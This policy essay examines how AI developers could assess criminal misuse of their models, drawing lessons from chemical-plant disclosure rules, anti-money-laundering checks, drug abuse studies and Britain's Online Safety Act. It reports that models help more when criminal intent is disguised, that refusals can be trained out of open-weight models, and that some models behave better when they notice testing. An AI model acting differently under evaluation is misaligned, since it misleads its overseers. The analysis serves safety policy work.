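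A test result for one type of fraud may not hold for another, because companies' safeguards are uneven. In Mai and colleagues' study, the models refused nearly all the requests about identity theft, many of which were technical, when testers stated a criminal purpose. The models became much more helpful when testers disguised that purpose. Disguising the purpose made less difference for romance scams and executive impersonation, where honest and dishonest requests look more alike.

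All of those tests used text. The AI Security Institute cautions that AI-made images, audio and video may help criminals more or less than text does. Its research plans on criminal misuse include tests of other media and of consumer apps for making and editing content. The voice cloner and the image generator would fall into this less studied area. A federal duty should require separate evidence on each group of similar crimes, and shouldn't allow a good result on weapons or hacking to count as evidence about the others.

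### Why tests can understate the risk

A tester who doesn't try very hard will make a model look safer than it is. In the biology trial, participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A determined criminal with months to practice might get much more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

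Mai and colleagues used only simple methods to get past safeguards, and they expect that expert red-teamers would get more help from the models. They also found that models tended to give more help when they reasoned for longer. A company that tested its model on a low reasoning setting and sold it with a high one could therefore underestimate how much help the model gives.

Test results also depend on whether the safeguards are on. The biology trial was run with the safety classifiers off, so it measured what the models could do for a novice without them. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times, so its result is closer to what an ordinary customer could get. An assessment needs both kinds of result, because the biology result shows how much harm could follow if the safeguards fail.

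A model's abilities also grow after testing, as users connect it to web browsers, databases and other software. Wallace and colleagues say that browsing substantially improves models' results on tests of biological risk. A company should test its model with the tools that users are likely to add, and test again when important new ones appear. The trials above used models from 2025, and labs have since released much stronger ones.

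Models sometimes notice that someone is testing them, as the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). If a model behaves better during tests than in normal use, the results will make it look safer than it is.

### Open-weight models

A developer that releases a model's weights has to assume that criminals will remove its safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts this and proposes a sensible standard of testing a reasonable range of the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

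Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version it could. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing. They trained one version of the model to stop refusing, and it then refused close to zero unsafe requests but kept its other abilities. They then trained it further on biology and on hacking.

The altered model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already rated below its "high" danger level. It beat o3 by one point on one biology test. It scored slightly higher than other open-weight models on some biology tests, but on most, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss.

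The researchers hadn't given the rival models the same extra training, so they may have exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which is an error on the side of caution. The comparison with rivals still shares a weakness with every post-AI baseline, because developers can justify each new release by pointing to the one before it.

OpenAI's study covered only biology and hacking, and a start-up couldn't afford to repeat it. But testing for fraud doesn't require the expensive part of that study, because a model that can write a good business letter can write a good scam letter once it stops refusing. The law could require the developer of any open-weight model within its scope to remove the refusals from a private copy and run its crime tests on that copy. Removing refusals is not an extreme scenario. Mai and colleagues were able to include two altered models in their study because other people had already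 made them and put them online.

Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of a model. The Chinese lab Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training material and from the practice environments used in later training, but kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

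*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to hacking skills solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the model still solved most of the tasks. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, because programmers who are good at fixing flaws are usually good at finding them.

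The result here also depends on the baseline. K3.1 Pro was a large advance over what anyone could already download from Moonshot, whose previous model, K3, solved only 33.3% of the tasks. But it added nothing compared with an open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the same idea. It cut several sources of biology-related data by about half when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without the cuts. Removing data can probably help, but developers shouldn't assume it has worked. They should also try training the missing skills back in, since a criminal group with money might do the same. If the model's test scores recover after a few days of cheap training, the cuts haven't achieved much.

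### Sexual images of children

A company that thoroughly tests whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children may commit the offense it is trying to prevent. The tester has to try to make such images, and in both Britain and the United States it can be a crime to create or possess them, even if they are computer-generated.

Hanson (2025) wrote *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* as a Home Office minister steering Britain's Crime and Policing Bill through the House of Lords. He explained that companies were "legally blocked" from testing for such images or faced "significant legal risk" if they did, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed.

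The resulting law, the Crime and Policing Act 2026, lets the government create a defense for authorized testers. The defense covers testing whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce illegal material, and whether the technology could be used to do so. It applies to sexual images of children, extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and written advice on abusing children.

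The Act doesn't authorize any testers by itself. Ministers have been able to make the necessary regulations since June 29, 2026, but Parliament has to approve the regulations, and the government then has to authorize each tester. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw permission. Testers who break the conditions could face a criminal fine. This caution is reasonable because a careless exception would attract the people the law is meant to stop.

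The same Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI model optimized to make sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the law, says the offense targets offenders who optimize models for this purpose, not AI developers. Authorized organizations could be allowed to possess such models to study them.

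The United States appears to have no equivalent. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, no federal law protects companies or researchers who want to run these tests, but federal authorities could create a safe harbor, a promise not to prosecute people who follow set rules. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, argues in the article that the government should encourage companies to make models as safe as they can because tens of millions of people use them every day.

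Two bills in Congress address related problems, but neither is aimed at a developer that needs to test what its own model can produce. The PROACTIV AI Data Act covers training data, which many companies do not screen for harmful material, according to Senator Cornyn's office. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* describes a voluntary federal framework for finding and removing abuse images from that data, with limited protection from liability. The second bill, which had passed one chamber by May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for the police, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*.

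An American developer without permission can use only indirect tests. It can check its training data against lists of known abuse images, see whether the model makes sexual images of adults, and send forbidden requests to the filter with the image generator disconnected. These tests are worth doing, but they can't show what the model would produce if the filter failed.

The gap is worst for an open-weight image generator. OpenAI's method would mean training a copy to make abuse images, which a start-up should not do, even with a license. Congress could authorize a few specialist organizations to test models for all developers, under strict rules on storing and destroying the results. The start-up would send its model to one of them before publishing the weights and receive a verdict without handling the images.

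## What would be published and what withheld

Many people would want to read the voice-cloning company's report on its product tests. A bank would want to know how often the clones get past voice checks like its own. Police would want to know how to recognize a recording made with the tool, and researchers would want to check the company's estimates. A swindler would want all of this too, especially details of any weakness the company had found in its safeguards but not yet fixed.

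The FRONTIER Act addresses this conflict only for catastrophic risks, but its rules on publication are the obvious ones to copy for ordinary crime.

### The FRONTIER Act's rules

The main public document would be the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model. It would cover the risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework, how much the developer relied on outsiders, and basic facts such as the model's intended uses.

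The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires only "information relating to" these subjects, so a company might comply with a paragraph saying that it tested for biological weapons and found the risk acceptable. Smaller frontier developers might publish even less, because the bill doesn't require them to have a framework and they may have no framework assessments to report.

A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or give a false impression in the report. A company that published three reassuring test results and hid a fourth that was alarming would probably break this rule. The bill excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company that sincerely relied on a weak test would probably not be in violation.

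The developer could redact material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or its methods of preventing risk, to protect public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It would have to tell readers what kind of material it had removed and why, keep that material for at least five years, and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy.

A developer could also postpone publication if it released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, for example to a few companies that defend power grids. Commerce would get the report immediately, and the public would get it once the developer released the model without those obligations. The delay makes sense for a short trial with a few users, but the bill doesn't limit how long the confidential release can last or how many customers it can include.

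Redactions to the verifiers' reports on the very largest developers face stricter rules. They can go only as far as is "reasonably necessary", and the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can ask the Under Secretary to review one that looks too broad. Neither rule applies to transparency reports. Commerce would hold the full text, but nobody would have to compare it with the public version, and readers would have no right to request a review. This is odd, since the transparency report is the only one of the two that every frontier developer would have to publish.

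The bill also exempts the verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, but its section on transparency reports contains no such exemption. The act's existing exemptions would cover trade secrets and classified material, but a passage that a company removed for public safety might be harder to protect. In 1999, a similar gap led Congress to restrict access to information about chemical plants.

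### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1990 Congress required American facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and required that the plans be available to the public. Each plan included a worst case, in which the facility released the largest amount of a chemical it kept in one vessel or pipe. The plan showed how far the effects would reach, how many people lived within that distance, and whether the area included schools or hospitals. About 15,000 facilities filed plans.

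The EPA considered putting the plans on the internet. Law enforcement and intelligence officials objected that anyone in the world could then search for a target without leaving a record. The FBI proposed a CD-ROM without the facilities' names, but government lawyers advised that the Freedom of Information Act would require the EPA to give the complete plans to anyone who asked, who could then post them online.

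Congress responded in August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which blocked requests for the worst-case data for one year. During that year the government had to study how much posting the data would increase the risk of crime and how much disclosure would encourage facilities to prevent accidents. It then had to write rules that minimized the risks of both crime and accidents. If it missed the deadline, the restrictions would lapse, so officials who wanted secrecy had to justify it in time.

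The Act barred officials from handing out the worst-case pages of a plan but let them tell residents what the pages contained. Most facilities also had to hold a public meeting about their plans, although small businesses could post a summary instead.

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release was "real and credible". Twice in the previous two years, police had caught domestic groups planning such a release, though nobody had yet succeeded in the United States. The department was mainly concerned that an online database would give anonymous users "one-stop shopping" for targets, even though some of the facts were already public.

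In the proposed rule that followed, EPA and the Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the department was most concerned about the distance a release would travel and the number of people in its path, because an attacker could use these figures to compare facilities and choose the deadliest. It was less concerned about information on how a release might happen, and least concerned about information on safety equipment.

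Test results can be more sensitive than test methods, though an AI regulator might expect the reverse. A table ranking voice-cloning tools by how many listeners they fool would help a scammer choose one, even without any instructions. The FRONTIER Act would make such a table easy to compile, because it would require developers to provide summaries in a machine-readable format.

In its own assessment, the EPA expected disclosure to prevent some serious accidents. Facilities covered by the program had reported about 1,900 of them in five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The agency's best evidence came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of industrial pollution. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose 28%, although the EPA acknowledged that publicity wasn't the only cause.

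The EPA also found that people rarely ask for paper records. Local emergency committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for information on hazardous chemicals, although some 560,000 facilities had to report to them. People were at least 250 times more likely to look at data on a website that ranked polluters. The online ranking was therefore both the most useful format for residents and the one the Justice Department had most reason to fear.

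The final rule was a compromise that gave the public limited access to the worst-case data. *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), a fact sheet on the rule from EPA and the Department of Justice, describes at least 50 federal reading rooms where visitors must show photo identification. They can read the data for up to ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, plus those near their home or workplace. They can take handwritten notes but cannot make copies.

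The agencies planned to put the less sensitive data online, along with a lookup tool. Users could enter an address and learn whether it might lie in any facility's danger zone, but the tool wouldn't name the facility.

### The evidence since 2000

The reading rooms still exist, but they have worked poorly for the public. In its February proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), EPA concedes that even large states have few of them and that they generally aren't near the communities at risk. Local officials were supposed to fill the gap, but within months of the 1999 Act, many were refusing even to obtain the data. They feared being fined for an accidental disclosure, although the Act punished only willful ones. About a third of local emergency committees are now inactive or of unknown status.

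The government has also repeatedly changed its policy on the less sensitive data. In 2017 the EPA required facilities to give information on chemical hazards to anyone who asked. It repealed that requirement in 2019, citing the Justice Department's assessment from 2000. In 2024 it restored the requirement, but only for requests from people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility. It also opened an online database that year, which it took down in 2025.

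The EPA now proposes to publish a fixed list of data through the database, which would have no map and which users could search only by county or facility name. Facilities would no longer have to answer requests. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objects that the EPA hasn't substantiated its security concerns. It adds that the missing database made it harder for the public to comment on the proposed changes.

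The EPA says it knows of no new data linking the publication of sensitive information from the plans to crime. It cites research that found records of 84 deliberate incidents at chemical and petrochemical sites, but no terrorist attack on a North American processing plant since the 1970s. The worst-case data have been off the government's websites the whole time, so it is unclear whether the restrictions prevented attacks or none would have happened anyway.

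The evidence of benefits is indirect too. Studies cited by the EPA found that people who receive information before an emergency know more about what to do and are more willing to do it. That is a good reason to inform them, but it doesn't show that facilities have fewer accidents when their neighbors are informed.

Opponents of disclosure haven't produced stronger evidence. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, warned in *ACC Calls on EPA to Change Course on Problematic Changes to RMP* that the 2024 rule could help "bad actors" choose a target. The Heritage Foundation published a comment on the 2026 proposal in which two former officials say disclosure alarmed chemical facilities, police and parts of the Department of Homeland Security. Their account shows that people who protect these sites take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that disclosure has led to an attack.

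### Whom secrecy protects

The best evidence that companies misuse security rules comes from the chemical industry. On August 28, 2008, a tank exploded at a Bayer plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. Another tank about 80 feet away could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal. A Bayer employee wouldn't tell an emergency dispatcher which part of the plant had exploded. Officials who didn't know what was burning told some 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

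Bayer then used a maritime security law to limit what federal investigators could publish. According to The Washington Times (2009), it stamped about 2,000 pages as sensitive security information, the first time a company had invoked that law in a Chemical Safety Board investigation. At the hearing recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2009), Bayer's chief executive admitted that the company had done this partly to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less methyl isocyanate. FAS (2009) reported that he also cited "legitimate security concerns".

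A company can have both motives for withholding the same page, which makes abuse hard to detect. The Coast Guard was responsible for judging the security labels, but at first it had to take the company's word for them, partly because it was unclear how the rules applied to chemical plants. A Commerce official reviewing an AI company's redactions could easily be in the same position.

The claim that secrecy mainly protects companies is stronger for a misuse assessment than for a chemical plant's worst case, though one company's admission doesn't prove it. A terrorist can't test how far the gas from an attack on a plant would spread, but a swindler can open an account with the voice-cloning company and test the product himself. He would learn little that he couldn't find out in an afternoon if the company published the share of listeners its product fools.

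The decision to publish a finding should depend, like the assessment of the product itself, on how much it would add to what criminals already have. A working method of getting past a safeguard would add a lot, and a detailed account of a fraud that nobody has tried might too. Results from tests run with the safeguards removed are harder to judge, because outsiders may not be able to repeat those tests.

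But a swindler gains almost nothing from learning that the company rejected a cheap safeguard or that it expects up to $20 million in added losses. Those might be the facts the company most wants to hide. Keeping most of an assessment secret would protect the company more than the public, but the exceptions are serious enough to need a separate, restricted document.

Rankings are the hardest case because criminals could use them to find the weakest product, but they could also embarrass its maker into fixing it. A company that hosts its own tool can often do that in days, while a chemical company may need years to rebuild a plant. Publishing comparisons of hosted products therefore seems worth the risk, as long as companies first get a short time to fix serious weaknesses.

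### Ways of dividing disclosure

The simplest arrangement is a public summary with a restricted annex, which the FRONTIER Act allows for verifiers' reports. But companies can move anything embarrassing into the annex. Congress could prevent this by listing what must always be public, such as the crimes assessed, the main results with their uncertainty, and the safeguards the company adopted or rejected.

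Delayed publication already works for software flaws. A researcher who finds one typically tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The deadline discourages the maker from ignoring the problem. The voice-cloning company could fix a weakness for all its customers at once and then publish the details. The start-up with the downloadable image generator couldn't, because people would keep their old copies. It should warn the public that its filter can fail but withhold the method for getting past it for as long as those copies remain in use.

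Vetted researchers could see more than the public. The 1999 Act required the EPA to give worst-case data to qualified researchers, including those from industry and public interest groups, but barred the researchers from sharing any of it. Under a rule like that, a researcher might discover that a company's estimate of added fraud was ten times too low and be unable to publish the figures that prove it. An AI law should let researchers publish their conclusions and supporting totals after officials quickly check them for dangerous details.

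Aggregate reports reveal the least about any one company. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to send Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized information on critical safety incidents, starting in 2028. A similar report on ordinary crime could total the expected losses from all voice-cloning products, but it wouldn't help a bank decide which products to worry about. Anonymity would also offer little protection for the largest models, since readers could often guess which of about five frontier developers a figure referred to.

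Another option is a lookup tool like the EPA's. A bank could enter the kind of voice check it uses and learn whether any assessed product had beaten it, but not which one. Only verified banks should have access, because a fraudster could use the same answer to choose which bank to target.

### A sample page

A page from the voice-cloning company's assessment might combine several of these methods. The figures below are invented, and each column adds to the ones before it.

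| Subject | Public | Also to police | To the regulator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes considered | Impersonation scams, extortion, passing bank voice checks | Warning signs in past cases | Possible new frauds that nobody has yet tried |
| Added losses | $1.6 million to $20 million a year before safeguards | Breakdown by type of scam | Full calculation and sales forecasts |
| Quality of the clones | 58% of listeners took the clone for the real speaker | How to tell whether a recording came from this tool | Raw results for each voice and language |
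| Account monitoring | Catches 80% of test swindlers and wrongly flags 2% of honest customers | Whom to contact for account records | The signals that trigger a flag |
| Proof of the speaker's consent | Testers got past the check in six hours, and the company fixed the weakness before release | Signs that someone has used the old method | The method and the repair |
| Safeguards turned down | A three-day wait for new customers, rejected because of lost sales | Nothing further | Internal estimates of the cost |

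The public column gives a bank enough information to decide whether to stop relying on voice checks. It also lets critics dispute specific points, such as whether lost sales justified rejecting the three-day wait.

Sharing the information in the police column would require a new channel, because the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would let the Attorney General see a verifier's full report on request but don't provide for sending test findings to local police. To avoid repeating the problem with local officials after 1999, the law should specify what officers can tell victims and banks, and it should protect those who disclose something by mistake.

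A company could most easily hide embarrassing facts in the regulator's column. An official with technical training should check a sample of redactions every year, and researchers and journalists should be able to challenge a redaction without knowing what it conceals. Congress could also borrow the 1999 Act's deadline and make each redaction expire after a year unless the company shows that the danger remains. The old way around the consent check would then become public once it no longer worked anywhere, while the signals used in account monitoring could stay secret for as long as they helped catch swindlers.

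## Assessments of criminal misuse in banking, medicines and online services

Chemical plants mostly assess the risk of accidents, and attackers are considered only in decisions about who may read the results. Three other regimes require firms to study deliberate abuse. Banks assess how criminals could launder money through a new service, drug companies study whether people will take a medicine to get high, and online services in Britain assess how their users could commit crimes. Congress could learn from the failures of all three regimes.

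### Banking

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering, which means disguising criminal proceeds as honest income. *Recommendation 15*, published by FATF's Caribbean affiliate (CFATF), contains its standard on new technologies. Under this standard, financial institutions should assess the laundering and terrorist-financing risks of new products, delivery methods and technologies before launch, then take appropriate measures to manage those risks.

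Like the voice-cloning company, a bank planning a payment app would consider which criminals might want the app and which features would attract them. FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach to Prepaid Cards, Mobile Payments* points to anonymity, cross-border use, and easy access to cash. The bank could then limit payment sizes or check customers' identities more carefully.

FATF can't fine a bank, so the standard works only through national law. The United Arab Emirates adopted it almost word for word. According to *4.1.8 Assessing New Product and New Technologies Risks*, from the country's central bank (CBUAE), firms must complete the assessment before launch.

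American rules are looser. Bank examiners follow a manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which brings together the banking regulators. The FFIEC's *BSA/AML Risk Assessment* says a bank "may need to" update its assessment when it introduces new products. RegReport's *Agencies emphasize risk-focused approach in BSA/AML exam manual updates* (2020) adds that banks have no fixed schedule for these updates.

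The FFIEC explains that examiners check whether a bank has identified and analyzed the risks of its products, services, customers and locations, and whether it has a process for keeping the assessment current. The bank chooses its own method. If the method is sound and the bank followed it, examiners shouldn't criticize individual decisions unless they undermine the bank's compliance. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit is similar, but a bank examiner can also pull customer files and transaction records to see whether money launderers are using a product the bank rated low risk.

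The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, proposed new rules on April 7, 2026, to replace its 2024 proposal, according to BDO. Banks would have to update their assessments promptly after any change that they know, or have reason to know, significantly alters their risk, according to McDermott's *FinCEN proposes fundamental reform of AML/CFT program*. Pillsbury interprets such changes as including new products. This is still weaker than requiring an update before launch, because a bank could argue that its risk didn't change until customers started using the product.

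Under the proposal, banks would also have to review the government's published list of priorities, which includes fraud, cybercrime and drug trafficking, and use it in their assessments where appropriate (FinCEN 2026, fact sheet). An AI law could easily include a similar requirement. The government has some idea which scams are growing fastest across the country, while the voice-cloning company has no way of knowing.

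The proposal would make enforcement harder in some cases. Regulators would reserve major action against banks with properly established programs for "significant or systemic failures", according to Rimon (2026) in *A Practitioner's Guide to FinCEN's New AML/CFT Rules*. Banking regulators would also have to consult FinCEN before taking some kinds of action. FinCEN wants banks to focus on their most serious risks rather than on a "check-the-box" exercise. That is reasonable, since banks that fear a penalty for every missing form will spend their money on paperwork. But a badly assessed product may not look like a systemic failure until a great deal of money has gone through it.

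In 2012, Commonwealth Bank of Australia began installing machines that accepted cash deposits at any hour, but it didn't assess their money-laundering risk until 2015. Deposits through the machines grew from about A$89 million over six months in 2012 to A$5.8 billion in the first half of 2016. Criminals used the machines heavily, and the bank failed to report more than 53,000 large cash transactions on time. In 2018 it agreed to pay a A$700 million penalty. Australian law already required a risk assessment, but apparently nobody outside the bank checked for one before the machines went into use.

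TD Bank's American business had a compliance program, but from 2018 to early 2024 it left about 92% of its transactions by volume, worth some $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and paid about $3 billion. Examiners visited the bank throughout those years, so regular access to a company's records doesn't guarantee that reviewers will act on what they find.

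The amount of crime the whole system prevents is also unclear. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. This figure understates the benefit because it leaves out criminals deterred by the checks, and nobody has a good count of them.

### Medicines

Before approving certain drugs, mainly those that act on the brain, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the company to study their potential for abuse. These include drugs that resemble a known drug of abuse or alter mood or perception. The company's application must include the abuse studies and propose how strictly the government should control the drug. The FDA's 2017 guidance, *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs*, describes a sequence that starts with cheap tests and moves to expensive ones if the results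 are worrying.

The assessment starts in the laboratory, where chemists test which brain receptors the drug attaches to, because a drug that acts on the same receptors as heroin might also be abused. They also check how easily someone could extract the active ingredient or change the way the drug is taken.

Researchers use animals to test whether the new drug is rewarding. In a self-administration study, they train a rat to press a lever for doses of a known drug of abuse, then substitute the new drug and see whether the rat keeps pressing. In a drug discrimination study, the rat learns to press one lever after receiving a known drug and another after receiving salt water. If it presses the first lever after a dose of the new drug, the two drugs probably feel alike. Researchers also give animals the new drug for weeks, stop it suddenly, and watch for withdrawal.

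If these results, or side effects such as euphoria in ordinary trials, suggest that people might abuse the drug, the company usually runs a human abuse potential study. The participants are people who already use similar drugs recreationally. A preliminary round excludes anyone who can't tell a known drug of abuse from a placebo. The rest take the new drug, the known drug and the placebo on different days, without knowing which is which. They rate how much they like each one at that moment on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. The study usually includes doses two or three times the prescribed amount, because people who abuse drugs don't keep to the prescribed dose.

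AI developers could learn from this design. Many participants in the biology and hacking trials were novices, while the FDA's method uses people with experience of the abuse being studied, tests the product outside its intended range, and includes a product already known to be dangerous. For the voice cloner, listeners would judge real voices, the new clones, and clones from a tool that scammers are known to use. If listeners could easily spot the older tool's clones, the test probably wouldn't be sensitive enough to show that the new tool was safe.

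#### Scheduling and controls after approval

FDA staff review the underlying data as well as the company's summary. The health department then recommends whether to place the drug in one of the five schedules of the Controlled Substances Act. The Act lists eight factors to consider:

- the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
- scientific evidence of its effects on the body
- the state of scientific knowledge about it
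- the history and current pattern of its abuse
- the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
- the risk to public health
- how likely it is to cause psychological or physical dependence
- whether it is an immediate precursor of a substance already under control

The Drug Enforcement Administration makes the final decision on scheduling a drug, but it must accept the health department's scientific findings and can't schedule the drug if the department recommends against it. The schedule determines how pharmacies store the drug, whether patients can get refills, and what records everyone must keep. A strong potential for abuse doesn't by itself prevent approval.

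A truly new drug has no history or current pattern of abuse to examine, so officials judge it by similar drugs, and sometimes they get it wrong. When the FDA approved the painkiller tramadol in 1995, the government did not make it a controlled substance, partly because Europeans had rarely abused it. It became one in 2014, after years of reports of abuse.

Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, a program of extra safeguards for a risky drug. The strictest programs limit who can prescribe or dispense the drug. The milder program for most opioid painkillers requires manufacturers to pay for training that doctors can decline. In 2020 the health department's inspector general concluded that the FDA's data were too weak to show whether this program worked.

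The program for fast-acting fentanyl was much stricter, but it also failed many patients. Doctors were supposed to prescribe these products only to people whose bodies had adjusted to opioids, because a dose could kill anyone else. A study of the program in *JAMA* (Rollman et al., 2019) found that between about a third and more than half of the patients didn't meet that condition. The FDA had been receiving reports on the program for years.

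#### What the process missed about opioids

OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, went on sale in 1996. The government already listed oxycodone in Schedule II, the strictest schedule for drugs with an accepted medical use, but it misjudged the slow-release tablet. The FDA let the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, state on the label that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability", although no study of actual abuse supported this. Users soon learned to defeat the slow-release mechanism, and the FDA removed the statement in 2001.

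The assessment also contained little about how much of the drug Purdue would sell, or to whom. Van Zee (2009), in *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin*, reports that sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, helped by a huge campaign aimed at doctors who treated common kinds of pain. The FDA couldn't have predicted that growth from a study of how much experienced users like a tablet. For the harm formula, it had some evidence on how attractive each tablet was but very little on how many tablets would be sold.

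In 2010 Purdue introduced a version of OxyContin that was harder to crush. Abuse of OxyContin fell, but *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths rose by enough to cancel out the benefit. Many users had switched to heroin. Swindlers turned away by one voice cloner's identity checks might similarly switch to a cloner without them.

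A safeguard can also increase harm. The maker of Opana ER, another opioid, changed the tablet to make it harder to snort, and some users began injecting it instead. Shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug, which was the first time the agency had tried to remove an opioid painkiller from the market because of abuse.

### Online services

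Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is the closest of the three to a misuse assessment for AI, because it covers common crimes by name. It applies mainly to search engines and to "user-to-user" services such as social networks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, groups more than 130 priority offences into 18 kinds in its June guidance, *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026). These include fraud, stalking, child sexual abuse, intimate image abuse, and drug and weapons offences.

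Ofcom recommends four steps:

1. The service identifies the crimes to assess and compares its own features with Ofcom's "risk profiles", which show the features most strongly linked to each crime.
2. It rates the risk of each kind of crime as negligible, low, medium or high, based on how likely the crime is and how much harm it would do.
3. It chooses safety measures, puts them in place and records its reasoning.
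4. It reports the results to its own management, checks whether the measures work and reviews the assessment, which Ofcom recommends doing at least once a year.

Every service should use user complaints, data on its users and records of past incidents. Large services, and those with several risk factors for a crime, should also consider evidence such as product tests and the views of outside experts. They must consider unintended uses as well as intended ones. A social network must assess the illegal posts its users might see and the ways criminals might use the network to commit or prepare an offense.

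Ofcom limits a company's freedom to give itself a low risk rating. For example, a file-sharing service that handles images should normally rate itself high risk for child abuse images, even if it has never found any, and needs strong reasons to choose a lower rating. The ratings describe the total risk on the service after its existing safeguards, rather than the risk it adds, so a service can't get a lower rating by pointing out that criminals could use a rival.

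The rules on timing are less sensible. A company must reassess before any significant change to its service, such as adding encrypted messaging or live video, or changing what its recommendation system promotes. But a new service has three months after it starts to finish its first assessment. A start-up can therefore launch a product built around a feature that an established network would have to assess before releasing. The delay may suit small companies that don't yet have users to study, but it wouldn't suit an open-weight model, which could spread widely in three months.

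The largest services must send Ofcom the records of their assessments and publish a summary. Other services must keep records but send them only if Ofcom asks. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

#### The first assessments

Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) reports "notable issues" in how companies had assessed risks and kept records, based on 104 records that Ofcom collected that year. The law firm Katten gives more detail in *New Year New Risk Assessment*. Ofcom's teams read more than 10,000 pages. Many records were of high quality, and most companies had identified the risk factors that Ofcom expected. But few had thought carefully about how those factors made crime more likely, and companies offered surprisingly little evidence that their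 safeguards worked. Of the 104 records, 69 did not name a person responsible for the assessment.

*What can we learn*, by another law firm, Wiggin, describes how some companies treated a lack of data as proof that nothing was wrong. A company that doesn't look for fraud will find very little, so it can honestly report that it has no evidence of a problem. Ofcom cited a video game company as a good example. The company had moderators and user controls but still rated its risk of illegal hate speech as high because of its size and the number of reports about voice chat.

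The ratings attracted the strongest criticism. In *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, complains that one major platform rated itself low risk for every harm it assessed. No platform rated itself high risk for showing children content about suicide, self-harm or depression. Yet in a survey the charity cites, more than a third of teenagers had seen such content or material on eating disorders on six of the largest sites in the previous week. The survey makes it very hard to believe that every rating was right, although it doesn't prove any particular one wrong, because exposure differs between sites.

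Ofcom asked 11 companies to revisit their records and five to reconsider their risk ratings. Katten says Ofcom took enforcement action against two. Ofcom gave Snap, the owner of Snapchat, a final chance to fix its assessment instead of opening a formal investigation. Snap submitted a revised version on December 1, 2025. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025) explains that the regulator closed the matter after seeing "significant and meaningful change". Digital Watch's *Ofcom releases public 4chan decision under UK online safety rules* reports that Ofcom found the message board 4chan had broken several duties, including the duty to assess illegal content.

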